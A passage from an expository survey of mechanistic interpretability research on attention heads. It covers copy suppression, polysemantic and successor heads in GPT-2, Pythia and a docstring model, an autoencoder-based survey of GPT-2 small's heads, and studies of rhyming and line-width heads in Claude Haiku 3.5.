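The label "negative name mover" is accurate for head 10.7 on ordinary IOI sentences, where the head attends to the name that the name movers copy and suppresses it. But the label is too narrow because it restricts the head to names, and incomplete because it omits that the head suppresses a word only if the model is already predicting it. Even within the IOI task, this condition is needed to explain why the head stops suppressing "Mary" once the name movers are gone. The distance explanation of the position signal was wrong in a stronger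 sense, since it failed even on IOI sentences when Kissane and colleagues changed the distance.

Researchers studying other tasks gave the same behaviour other narrow labels. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that lower the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences, the opposite of induction. McDougall and colleagues measured this "anti-induction" in heads from several model families and compared it with how strongly the same heads suppress the correct name in IOI. Among heads that did both, including head 10.7, the two scores were strongly correlated. A copy suppression head will suppress a token that an induction head predicts from earlier in the text, whether the text is a random sequence or an IOI sentence.

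*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the head another role. In its experiment, the prompt states something false, and GPT-2 small can either repeat it or recall the true fact. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 appeared to support the true fact, and removing both lowered the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Copy suppression would be a simpler explanation. The heads would suppress the false answer because it appears in the prompt and the model is about to repeat it, so they wouldn't need to store or recognise facts.

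McDougall and colleagues leave open why training produces such a head. Removing its direct effect makes the model's predictions more confident, which fits Wang and colleagues' idea of hedging. But the head might have formed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, with better-calibrated confidence as a side effect. "Copy suppression" describes what the head does under either explanation, so it is a safer label than one that implies a purpose.

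The evidence for one broad role is also weaker in larger models. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copies on ordinary text, but each had a much smaller effect than head 10.7. Some of these heads didn't show anti-induction, although one head in GPT-2 small shows both copy suppression and anti-induction. On IOI sentences, the researchers found no clear division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it.

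## Two heads found doing several unrelated jobs

"Copy suppression" replaced several narrow labels for head 10.7 with one broader description. Researchers have also found two heads in other models that no single description seems to fit.

### Head 1.4 in the docstring circuit

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studies a small model without MLP layers that Neel Nanda had trained on English text and Python code. The task is to predict the next argument name in a docstring, the note inside a Python function that describes its arguments. Suppose a function takes the arguments "load, size, files, last", and its docstring has already described "load" and "size" on lines beginning with ":param". After the third ":param", the next word should be "files". The model predicts the correct name about 75% of the time.

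It could do so by counting lines, or by finding the argument that follows "size" in the definition. Heimersheim and Janiak think the model does some of both. To isolate the second method, they added extra arguments to the definition so that counting would give the wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 56%. On these prompts, the circuit works as follows:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 attends from the comma after "size" back to "size" and writes that name at the comma. Head 2.0 then moves it to the position of "files", which now records that "size" came just before.
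2. In the docstring, head 1.4 attends from the third "param" to the "size" that followed the second "param", and writes that name at the third "param".
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the name at the third "param" to find the matching record in the definition. They attend to "files" and copy it.

Head 1.4 therefore has two roles. It is a "fuzzy" previous token head in the definition, where it spreads its attention over the last few tokens, and an induction head in the docstring. Heimersheim and Janiak could see both roles because they patched each head separately at each token position. Head 1.4 mattered at the comma when they changed the earlier arguments in the definition, and at the third "param" when they changed the names in the docstring.

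The eight-head circuit chose the right argument in 42% of cases, compared with 17% by chance. Adding three more heads raised this to 58%, and removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy from 56% to 72%. The circuit is clearly incomplete, but the evidence for head 1.4 comes from the patching experiments and doesn't depend on having found every other head.

They next tested what makes head 1.4 switch between the two patterns. They used short prompts consisting of a special token, three different words and the same special token again. A pure induction head would attend from the second special token to the first of the three words, and a pure previous token head would attend to the last.

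| Special token | Where head 1.4 attends |
|---|---|
| "param", or a new line with six spaces | Mostly the first word, like an induction head |
| Comma | The current token and a few before it |
| Equals sign | Similar, with less attention to the current token |
| Most other words, such as "lemon" | Only the start-of-text token |

Heimersheim and Janiak interpret the last pattern as the head being inactive. The current token alone doesn't determine which pattern the head produces. When they replaced the third word with an equals sign, the comma produced the induction pattern instead. They suggest that this helps with default values, as in "size=None, files".

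That suggestion still allows head 1.4 to have a single role, which could be finding the most recent argument name. In "size, files", that name comes right before the comma. In "size=None, files", it is further back, after the previous comma, where induction would find it. In the docstring, it comes after the previous "param". If head 1.4 is finding the name in all three cases, the two labels describe one job in different kinds of code. To rule this out, researchers would need to find head 1.4 doing something useful unrelated to argument names.

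### Five million rows of attention

Later in 2023, a follow-up team ran the model on 5,000 prompts sampled from its training data and collected about 5 million rows of head 1.4's attention pattern. Each row shows how the head, at one position, divides its attention among that position and all earlier ones. The team assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention.

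Attention to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour. The next largest groups were inactive rows, in which the head attended to the tokens that mark the start or end of a text, and rows that fitted none of the team's categories. Another category covered mixtures of previous-token attention and induction. For two common tokens, a new line followed by three spaces and a new line followed by seven spaces, about 87% of rows were unclassified.

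An unclassified row isn't necessarily evidence of another role. A row with 90% of its attention on the last few tokens would fail the 95% rule, even though the previous-token label describes it fairly well. But the team also found consistent patterns among these rows that they hadn't defined in advance. In one, the head attends from an indented new line to an earlier one with more indentation. They believe this pattern accounts for most of the unclassified rows at the two new-line tokens. In another, the head seemed to attend from the word "width" to recent arithmetic operators.

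The indentation pattern doesn't fit the idea that head 1.4 attends to argument names. Still, these counts don't show whether the model uses the head's output.

### Ablating one position at a time

To find out which patterns matter, the team wrote code prompts for three of them. Each prompt was modelled on code in the training data and had an obvious next token. At one chosen position, they made head 1.4 attend only to the start-of-text token. This is a mild ablation, because the head already attends there when it seems to be inactive.

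| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Mean probability of correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Bigger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Fuzzy previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The model clearly depends on the head for all three behaviours. It depends on it least for the previous-token behaviour, where it usually still ranks the right token first without the head, though with a much lower probability.

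The team then repeated the ablation at every other position in the prompts. In the induction prompts, ablating the head where it acted as an induction head lowered the probability of the right token by about 20 percentage points, and ablating it anywhere else lowered it by less than 5. In the other two sets, the drop was 40 to 45 points at the relevant position and negligible elsewhere. The other positions serve as a control, because general damage to the model would probably have appeared at many of them.

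Ablating the head at every position would remove both of its steps in the docstring circuit, and the drop in accuracy wouldn't show that there were two. The head's effects can also cancel. If its output at one position raises the right answer's logit by 2 and its output at another lowers it by 2, removing both could leave the answer unchanged, and the head would look irrelevant.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured how often this kind of pooling misleads. They scored the connections between components in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and ranked them twice, once letting positive and negative scores at different positions cancel and once not. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used one ranking method on different samples of the data. They found a similar difference, 17.5%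 against 3.6%, when they checked whether pooling favours connections with small effects at many positions over those with a large effect at one.

The main weakness of the follow-up is that the team chose prompts where they already knew the head would show each pattern. The ablations show that head 1.4 has at least three uses, but not how much each contributes on ordinary text. All three sets of prompts contain code, so the tests don't cover what the head does in English prose.

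### Successor heads and what their weights show

A successor head raises the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "3" after "2". In *mechanistically interpreting time in gpt 2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues found one by prompting GPT-2 small with text like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". When they converted each head's output directly into token predictions, only head 9.1 ranked the correct day above the other six on every prompt. It put just 21% of its attention on the day it had to increment and attended mostly to the start-of-text token. Forcing it to attend only to the day improved the model's answers.

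*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports heads that map an item in an ordered list to the next one, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Researchers can recognise these heads from the weights. To test a head, they take the model's representation of a list item after the first MLP layer, pass it through the head's OV circuit, and check which list item's logit rises most. If that is usually the next item, the head can do succession.

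Ameisen and Batson repeated this test at Anthropic on an 18-layer model, using numbers, letters, days and months. The best head raised the correct successor most for about 80% of items, and the second best for about 60%. The top three heads by this measure ranked first, third and fifth for impact when they ablated every head in turn on full sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". So the heads use this ability when the model is counting.

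The weights also suggest how succession works. When the best head attends to "1", it raises the logit of "2" most, but it also raises those of "two", "second", "February", "3" and "4". Ameisen and Batson wrote the tables for all the model's heads as weighted sums of shared components. One component moves to the next item but partly loses which list it is in. Some others preserve the kind of list but lose the position. If, for the input "1", the first component adds 2 to the logits of "2", "two" and "February", and another adds 1 to every numeral, the totals are 3 for "2", 2 for "two" and "February", and 1 for "3", which is roughly the observed order. This fits the finding of Gould, Ong and colleagues that models represent an item's position separately from its list. They also found that successor heads increment numbers using features shared by numbers with the same last digit.

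This is unusually good evidence for a mechanism, but it can't show that the heads have only one role. Ameisen and Batson's test used list items as inputs and counted only list items as outputs, so a head that also did something with other words would get the same score. They say they don't know in which contexts the model uses these heads.

### Head 12.0 and acronyms

Gould, Ong and colleagues studied the successor head of Pythia 1.4B, head 12.0, on passages sampled from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They examined both the head's total reduction in loss and its "winning cases", the positions where it helped more than any other head.

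They sorted the cases by comparing the tokens that the head attended to most with the token that actually came next:

- **Succession:** the next token is the successor of an attended token.
- **Greater-than:** the next token comes later in the same list but isn't the immediate successor, as when the head attends to "3" and the next token is "7".
- **Copying:** the next token is one that the head attends to.
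- **Acronym:** the next token is an acronym that ends with the first letter of the attended word, as when the head attends to "Organization" and the next token is "WHO".

| Behaviour | Share of winning cases | Share of loss reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| Acronym | 23.8% | 10.8% |
| Greater-than | 18.9% | 10.5% |
| Copying | not listed separately | 11.7% |
| Other | 14.0% | 28.7% |

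Succession is head 12.0's most common use by both measures, but it accounts for less than half of either total. Copying doesn't appear among the winning cases, probably because many other heads also copy, so head 12.0 can help without being the most helpful. An analysis of only the winning cases would have missed that role almost entirely.

Some of the four categories may be related. "Greater-than" could be an imprecise form of succession. In Anthropic's model, the best successor head also somewhat promoted later items in the list and almost always suppressed earlier ones, which would produce greater-than behaviour without any additional mechanism. Succession and greater-than together make up 62.3% of winning cases and 48.7% of the loss reduction. Acronyms are much harder to explain as succession, because turning "Organization" into a token that ends in "O" has no obvious connection with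 turning "Monday" into "Tuesday". They are therefore the strongest evidence that the head is polysemantic.

Work on GPT-2 small suggests that the two jobs don't have to share a head. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) traces how the model completes prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (" with "CKL". The model relies mostly on four heads: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. The successor head, 9.1, isn't in the circuit. But the prompts used words whose capital letter is a token of its own, so the heads could attend to the right letter and copy it. Head 9.9 is also one of the name movers in the IOI circuit, and copying could explain both labels. Producing an acronym from a whole-word token like "Organization" requires an extra step, so the two results may involve different mechanisms even though both concern acronyms.

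García-Carrasco and colleagues also describe some of their heads as having multiple roles, and compare them with head 1.4. Heads 8.11 and 10.10 copy the next letter of the acronym to the end of the prompt, along with information about the preceding word. Earlier heads have already written some of that information at the next letter's position, so a head can copy both by attending to that one position. This is weaker evidence of separate jobs than head 1.4's different attention patterns.

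*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the successor head's extra behaviours as evidence for attention superposition. The researchers trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of thousands of small heads that each write in only one direction, with few active at any token. In Pythia-160M, this produced separate small heads for succession and for abbreviations. About half of the small heads came mainly from one original head, and the rest were spread over two or more.

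This supports the idea that attention layers contain functional units smaller than heads. It doesn't show whether the original successor head in Pythia-160M also completed acronyms. The successor unit that He and colleagues show is in layer 6, and their example abbreviation units are in that layer and others. Head 12.0's behaviours don't require superposition either, since a head can write unrelated outputs in different directions.

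### Why the two tests aren't interchangeable

The evidence for head 1.4 consists of attention patterns on ordinary text and ablations on specially written prompts. For head 12.0, Gould, Ong and colleagues directly measured the head's effect on prediction in ordinary text. Their shares are therefore more meaningful than counts of attention rows, because each use of the head is weighted by how much it helps prediction. However, the shares leave out positions where the head makes predictions worse, so a role that usually does harm could be missing from the table.

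Their test would also have missed most of what head 1.4 does in the docstring circuit, where it works almost entirely through heads 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. Head 12.0 is halfway through a 24-layer model, so it too may have other roles that work through later layers.

Attention patterns would be a poor guide to head 12.0, because they can't distinguish incrementing a word from copying it. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) searched three models for successor heads by looking for heads that attend strongly to the latest item in a sequence. All three models could continue sequences, with accuracies between 76% and 81%. In OLMo and OLMoE, the top candidates put at least 78% of their attention on the latest item, but in Pythia 1B, the top candidate put only 7% there and 91% on the token before it. The paper concludes that Pythia's succession mechanism is structured differently.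 The search may instead have found an ordinary previous token head, and attention alone can't show which explanation is right.

### How one set of weights does several jobs

Neither case shows how a head's fixed weights carry out its separate jobs. Each job may have its own directions in the QK and OV circuits, as in the toy example with surnames and brackets, but nobody has demonstrated this in head 1.4 or head 12.0.

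For head 1.4, the puzzle is mainly about the QK circuit. The head writes the name "size" at a new position in both parts of the docstring circuit, but it finds that name differently in each. Heimersheim and Janiak identified some of the inputs involved. Head 0.2 probably supplies the previous-token record that induction needs, and head 0.4 helps head 1.4 favour the most recent docstring line. When they swapped head 0.4's attention between two lines, head 1.4 attended to a different place, whereas swapping the positional embeddings had little effect. This explains how the head chooses between two possible induction targets, but not why a comma usually triggers a different pattern from "param". The follow-up team tried to work out the mechanism and reported no meaningful progress.

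They believe the model uses one head for many purposes because this saves parameters. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which reads operations from heads' weights, offers some indirect support by finding that smaller models tend to encode more relations in a single head. But a head that encodes several relations might still have one general function, such as recalling facts, and random initialization could also give unrelated jobs to the same head.

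It is harder to tell whether head 12.0's OV circuit keeps its two functions separate. A head's output doesn't depend on why it attended to a token, so when head 12.0 attends to "Monday" to predict "Tuesday", its acronym function might also promote tokens that end in "M". Differences in how "Monday" is represented in the two contexts could prevent this, or the head might write both signals and other components might then make the acronym unlikely. A weight test that counts only list items as outputs can't distinguish these possibilities.

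## All 144 heads of GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that about 90% of them have several unrelated roles. People usually quote this figure for how common polysemantic heads are. One person made the estimate by reading ten SAE features per head, so its meaning depends on how the team chose those features and what that person counted as unrelated.

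### Assigning features to heads

The features come from the same SAEs that revealed the "and" signal in the IOI circuit. Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE per layer on the concatenated outputs of all 12 heads, so a single feature can combine the outputs of several heads. They took each head's output before it passes through $W_O$, when it has 64 numbers, so the SAE's input has 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. Working before $W_O$ keeps the heads separate. After that matrix, the layer adds the 12 outputs together, and a feature's direction no longer shows which head produced it.

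Each feature's direction $d_i$ is also a list of 768 numbers, and it divides into 12 slices, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

The shares add up to one, so a feature spread evenly over the layer gives each head 0.083. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, shows a layer 9 feature that is nearly even, with every head's share between 0.07 and 0.09.

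A single head can account for most of a direction even when its share is well below one. Suppose one head's slice has length 0.9, the whole direction has length 1, and the other 11 heads split the remaining squared length evenly. Each of their slices then has length of about 0.13, for a total of 1.45. The first head's share is 0.9/2.35, or 0.38, even though it accounts for 81% of the direction's squared length.

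For each head, the team ranked the layer's features by this share and kept the top ten. These features belong most exclusively to the head, but they are not necessarily the ones it writes most often or the ones that affect predictions most. A feature like the one on Neuronpedia would rarely reach a top ten, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses behaviour that depends on several heads at once. They had already seen an example in a two-layer model, where one feature marks questions that begin with "Which" and raises the logit of the question mark. Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variation in that feature's activation.

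### What one reader found

Robert Krzyzanowski, one of the two lead researchers, read the ten features for each of the 144 heads and looked for groups among them. A dashboard for each feature showed the 20 passages that activate it most, samples of weaker activations, the earlier tokens that contributed, and the output tokens whose logits it changes.

Krzyzanowski mostly didn't know which heads other researchers had studied, so agreement with known labels is a useful check. All ten features of head 4.11 fitted its label in the IOI circuit, "previous token head". The survey also found roles nobody had described. Head 8.1, for instance, seems to copy prepositions such as "with" and "from" from earlier in the text. Features in layers 0 to 3 mostly responded to single tokens, word pairs and other simple patterns. Features in the middle layers were more abstract, and head 7.9 responded to phrases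 that give reasons. In the last layer, features were mostly grammatical again.

For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The full split was as follows:

| Reader's judgement of the ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| Everything else | 118 |

The 90% figure covers the 130 heads in the last three rows, including eight for which only one or two features out of ten didn't fit. If those eight count as having one role, the figure falls to 85%. "Everything else" combines two very different findings, heads with three clear roles and heads whose features showed no pattern.

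### Testing head 10.2 without the autoencoder

Kissane and colleagues tested head 10.2 by ablation alone to check that separate groups of features can reflect separate roles. The head's top features suggested two behaviours. One was copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", where the second 8 repeats the first. The other was completing web addresses, for example with the letters and digits that follow "pic.twitter.com/".

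They wrote artificial prompts for each behaviour, ablated every head in layer 10 in turn, and measured the average change in loss. Ablating head 10.2 raised the average loss more than ablating any other head in the layer, on both sets of prompts.

This is good evidence that the model uses head 10.2 for both jobs, which also seem different in kind. Copying a digit means finding a particular token and repeating it. The string in a shortened web address is close to random, so a head can at most favour the sort of fragments that appear there. A description that covers both jobs would probably be too broad to rule much out.

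But the team picked head 10.2 because its two groups were clear. When they looked for the suspected behaviours of other heads in ordinary text, the results were messier, partly because their first descriptions were too broad. For example, they had written "succession" instead of the correct "succession for integers". The test shows that the method can find real polysemanticity, but not how often it is right about the other 129 heads.

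### Two induction heads that need different matches

The survey also found a difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5, which are both induction heads. It had long been unclear why a model would have several induction heads in one layer. The top features of head 5.1 fired mainly when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text, as when "A B C" appears and the model later reaches "A B". For head 5.5, a match on B alone seemed to be enough.

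Kissane and colleagues confirmed this without SAEs. They first built sequences of random tokens, varying how many tokens repeated before the one to predict, and measured the average attention each head paid to the token that induction would copy. With a one-token match, head 5.5 averaged about 0.7, while head 5.1 averaged below 0.3. With longer matches, head 5.1 rose above 0.7.

They then took real examples of longer matches from the training data and replaced the A before the second B with a random token, so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct token's logit also rose sharply for longer matches, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant. In a random sample of training text, when head 5.1 attended strongly, it was usually following a match of two or more tokens, and head 5.5 was usually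 following a match of one.

Both heads do induction, so the problem here is that the label is too coarse to predict where each one will attend, not that the heads are polysemantic. The standard random-token test couldn't have separated them, because almost every repeated token in it is part of a long repeated sequence, and both heads pass. The difference matters in ordinary text, where single tokens recur constantly. After "the", a head that matches one token may have dozens of earlier places to attend to, while a head that also needs the word before "the" to match will have far fewer.

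### Is 90% a lower bound?

Kissane and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the share of polysemantic heads. They reason that a feature outside the main group is enough to show a second role, but a head with ten related features may still have a second role that appears further down the list.

The second half of this is clearly right. The SAEs have 344,064 features in total (24,576 in most layers and 49,152 in two), and the survey looked at 1,440 of them. Head 0.1 shows what such a small sample can miss. The survey's notes on it list only that its six highest-ranked features respond to variants of "of". *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) measured how strongly each of the 144 heads attends from a repeated word back to its first occurrence. Head 0.1 ranked first, with attention 146 times as strong as that from new words to a random earlier position. It is also one of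 the duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit.

Balogh also gives evidence of extra roles that doesn't depend on SAEs. Replacing the outputs of heads 0.1, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0 with their averages raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. Together, these four heads must therefore do more than detect repetition.

The first half of the argument is weaker because a feature that doesn't fit the group is evidence of a second role only if the feature is real, the reader understood it, and it is meaningfully unrelated to the others.

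Many of the SAEs' features had no clear meaning. When the team rated 30 random features per layer, the share they could interpret ranged from 97% in three of the layers down to 60% in layer 8. A feature that nobody can interpret won't fit a group, so it can disqualify a head that really has one role. If every head had a single role, and the features in a top ten were as interpretable as random ones and independent of one another, a head in layer 9, where the rate was 77%, would have ten interpretable features only 7% of the time. Across all layers, about 35 heads would pass, and the other 76% would be wrongly classed as polysemantic. These assumptions are crude, and features that belong mostly to one head may be easier to interpret than average, but the calculation shows that the survey's result isn't a strict lower bound.

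Errors in the SAEs add to the problem. Replacing a layer's attention output with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of that output's contribution to prediction, depending on the layer. On the IOI task, the reconstructions for layers 1 to 6 worked well, but those for later layers distorted the model's predictions. Kissane and colleagues suspect their late-layer SAEs lack some features for the negative name mover heads. Those heads include 10.7, which has one of the best-tested single roles of any head but doesn't appear in the survey's list of notable heads.

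The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. The unstable features tended to be rare, to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, and to have little effect on predictions. If a few of them appeared among a head's top ten features, a head with a single role could look mixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement in a far larger SAE for Llama 3 8B, where only 30% of features were shared between seeds. They also found that SAEs with the older design, which the survey used for GPT-2 small, were more stable than a popular newer type. Neither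 result comes from SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's attention outputs, so they suggest a risk to this survey but don't measure it.

### What counts as unrelated

Even with perfect features, the reader would have to decide which ones belong together, and the survey had no fixed rule for deciding. A large SAE often splits one general feature into many specific ones. In the two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found 450 features that each behaved like induction for one particular word, such as "'board' is next by induction". An induction head's top ten features may therefore involve ten unrelated words. Krzyzanowski counted such a set as one role, which seems right because the head does the same thing with each word.

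Head 5.10, by contrast, was labelled polysemantic. All ten of its features recognise a context and raise the logits of words that fit it, but Krzyzanowski chose the label because some of the contexts are unrelated. The team admits that it could equally be called a general "context" head with a single role. Both heads apply one operation to varied content, and the survey's method gives no reason to count varied words as one role but varied contexts as several.

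The survey also had only one reader, so there is no measure of how often a second would agree. Two approaches reached different conclusions about head 3.0. The survey identified it as a duplicate token head from eight of its ten features, in line with the IOI circuit. Balogh ranks it 50th out of 144 on a duplicate-token score and concludes that it attends broadly to earlier text whether or not anything repeats. Balogh's evidence is mixed, though. On natural text, head 3.0 still attended 15 times as much to repeated tokens as to others. On the test that led to the new label, induction heads 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10 got exactly the same score as head 3.0, so the test may not distinguish a head that attends broadly from one that is at rest.

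*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* proposes a fixed rule that would make the judgement repeatable. Its method, MAPS, uses the OV circuit's table of logit effects to test each head for 20 relations, such as country to capital or adjective to comparative. The relations fall into four categories: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. A head counts as implementing a relation if it strongly promotes the right answer for at least 15% of the relation's pairs. In GPT-2 xl, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, 38% of the heads that implemented any relation implemented relations from more than one category.

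This is much lower than 90%, but the two figures measure different things. MAPS can find only the relations on its list, so it would miss both functions of head 10.2. About 950 of GPT-2 xl's 1,200 heads matched none of the listed relations. But MAPS found extra functions in every previously labelled head that it checked, including name mover 9.9, which the survey lists as a candidate for a single role.

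In MAPS, the share of classified heads that span several categories falls from 38% in GPT-2 xl to 20% in two Pythia models and 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. This is weak evidence against the claim in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that larger models seem to have more polysemantic heads because they pack more functions into each head. It is weak because the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B also scores 11%, so architecture may matter more than size, and because a list of 20 relations probably covers less of what a large model's heads do.

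With a fixed rule, someone also has to decide what counts as a separate function. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) calls a head polysemantic if ablating it changes how well the model distinguishes more than one visual feature, such as colour and shape, by more than a set threshold. A head that does one general thing for every feature would count as polysemantic under this rule, and such heads may exist in language models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes "general-purpose" heads that help with different word relations, grammatical problems and translation directions, and suggests that their outputs in these cases share a component.

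Most heads in GPT-2 small probably do more than one thing, since the survey, the ablations and the weights all support this. The 90% figure is much less certain. It is the share of heads for which one reader judged that the ten most exclusive features weren't closely related, and the true share of polysemantic heads could be higher or lower.

### The cost of labelling

The survey also gives an idea of how much work it takes to label heads when one name per head isn't enough. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but ten features per head still came to 1,440. If a person needed two minutes per feature, the survey would take 48 hours, and reading all 344,064 features would take more than five years of full-time work. At that rate, reading ten features for each of the 5,120 heads in Llama 3.1 70B would take about 1,700 hours.

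Language models can do much of the reading. MAPS used GPT-4o to describe 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B from lists of the token pairs each head promotes. GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the heads. In 80% of the cases they checked, human judges agreed with it about whether a pattern was present. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

Cheaper labels don't remove a second cost, which comes from the connections between heads. Suppose head A writes something that head B reads. If each has one role, there is one case to check, namely whether A's output in its role affects B in its role. If each has two roles, there are four cases, and a path through three such heads has eight. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other. The number of cases grows with the square of the number of roles:

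| Roles per head (illustration) | Cases to check across all pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,504 |
| 2 | 38,016 |
| 3 | 85,536 |

A head can also use what it reads in its query, key or value, which could triple each of these numbers. Most of these cases would be empty because the two roles never apply to the same text. For example, a head that completes web addresses produces little that a head handling people's names can use. But a researcher can skip those cases only after finding all the roles of both heads, and a list of ten features isn't enough to identify them all.

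## Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 examined on ordinary text

Labelling every head in a large model may be impractical, but researchers can study a few closely. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues studied four attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024. Earlier work at the company had named two of them for their roles in particular tasks, one in breaking lines of text and the other in answering multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues looked at what the heads do on text that wasn't chosen with those tasks in mind.

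### Three ways of looking at a head

The simplest view in their tool, HeadVis, shows where a head attends in passages from a large dataset. The code that Luger and colleagues released samples passages from ten bands of the head's activity, from weakest to strongest, because looking only at a head's strongest examples can hide its other functions, as it can with a neuron.

Another HeadVis view plots the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where the head writes most. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions along which these vectors vary most. If the points form separate clusters, the head may have separate functions. Luger and colleagues use the plots only to suggest hypotheses, because a plot might leave out the directions that distinguish two functions, or show clusters whose differences don't affect the attention score.

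To find out why a head attends to a token, they use a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The residual stream at each position is roughly a sum of features. The score between two positions is therefore roughly a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; v_a W_Q W_K^\top v_b^\top$$

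Here $f_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$ at position $i$, and $v_a$ is the feature's direction. The features come from a learned dictionary of 10 million. The full score also includes constant terms and terms for what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The largest terms show which feature at the current position matched which feature at the earlier one. A similar calculation for the OV circuit shows which features the head read and which it wrote.

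The feature pairs behind a token's attention score explain the score but not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of other tokens. A token with a score of 4 gets 98% of the attention if the only other token scores 0, but 12% if the other token scores 6. The same feature pairs produce the 4 in both cases. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss any rule of the form "attend to A if it is there, and otherwise to B".

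### An induction head that matches sounds

Luger and colleagues looked for induction heads by scoring each head on prefix matching, as Olsson and colleagues had, but used ordinary text instead of random sequences. They found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often work only when the same token recurs, while those in the middle layers also work with looser matches, which this score doesn't count.

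One head that matches tokens more loosely is active on rhymes. In one passage, it attends from the end of "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm", which is ordinary induction. But it attends most strongly from "gleam", which hasn't occurred before, to the line break after "dream". The largest term in the attention score pairs a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then converts a "this is a line break" feature into a "say a line break" feature.

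The rhyming head differs from a literal induction head only in its looser matching rule. Both find a place where the preceding text resembles the current token, and copy what came next. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words with their translations or opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first item of one list with the first item of another. These examples support Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads match loosely as well as exactly. However, the detailed evidence for the rhyming head comes from a single passage, so it doesn't show how much of the head's activity involves rhyme.

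Several matches can contribute to a single act of induction. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that a "Mary" feature at the end of the prompt matched a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". A feature for the names of aunts and uncles was also active at both tokens and matched itself. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak, so the heads used at least two independent channels. But both channels directed attention to the same token for the same purpose, so it would be odd to call them two roles.

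### The line-width head

The label "line width" comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, in which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku predicts line breaks. Source code, old emails and scanned documents often have a maximum line length. To continue such a text, the model has to infer the maximum, count the characters in the current line and check whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

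Some heads attend from each line break to the previous one and estimate the number of characters in between. Gurnee and colleagues analyzed the basis for the label in less detail than the rest of their paper. They mainly studied how the model counts characters within the current line and left open how it combines the widths of several earlier lines.

They also found that many heads share the work of counting characters. Five heads in layer 0 together predict the current line's character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Luger and colleagues don't consider the line-breaking heads an example of attention superposition, because each one is interpretable on its own.

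Gurnee and colleagues checked what the important counting heads do on other text. In records of code changes, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attend instead to the delimiter "@@", where the model might reasonably start its count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, it drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one.

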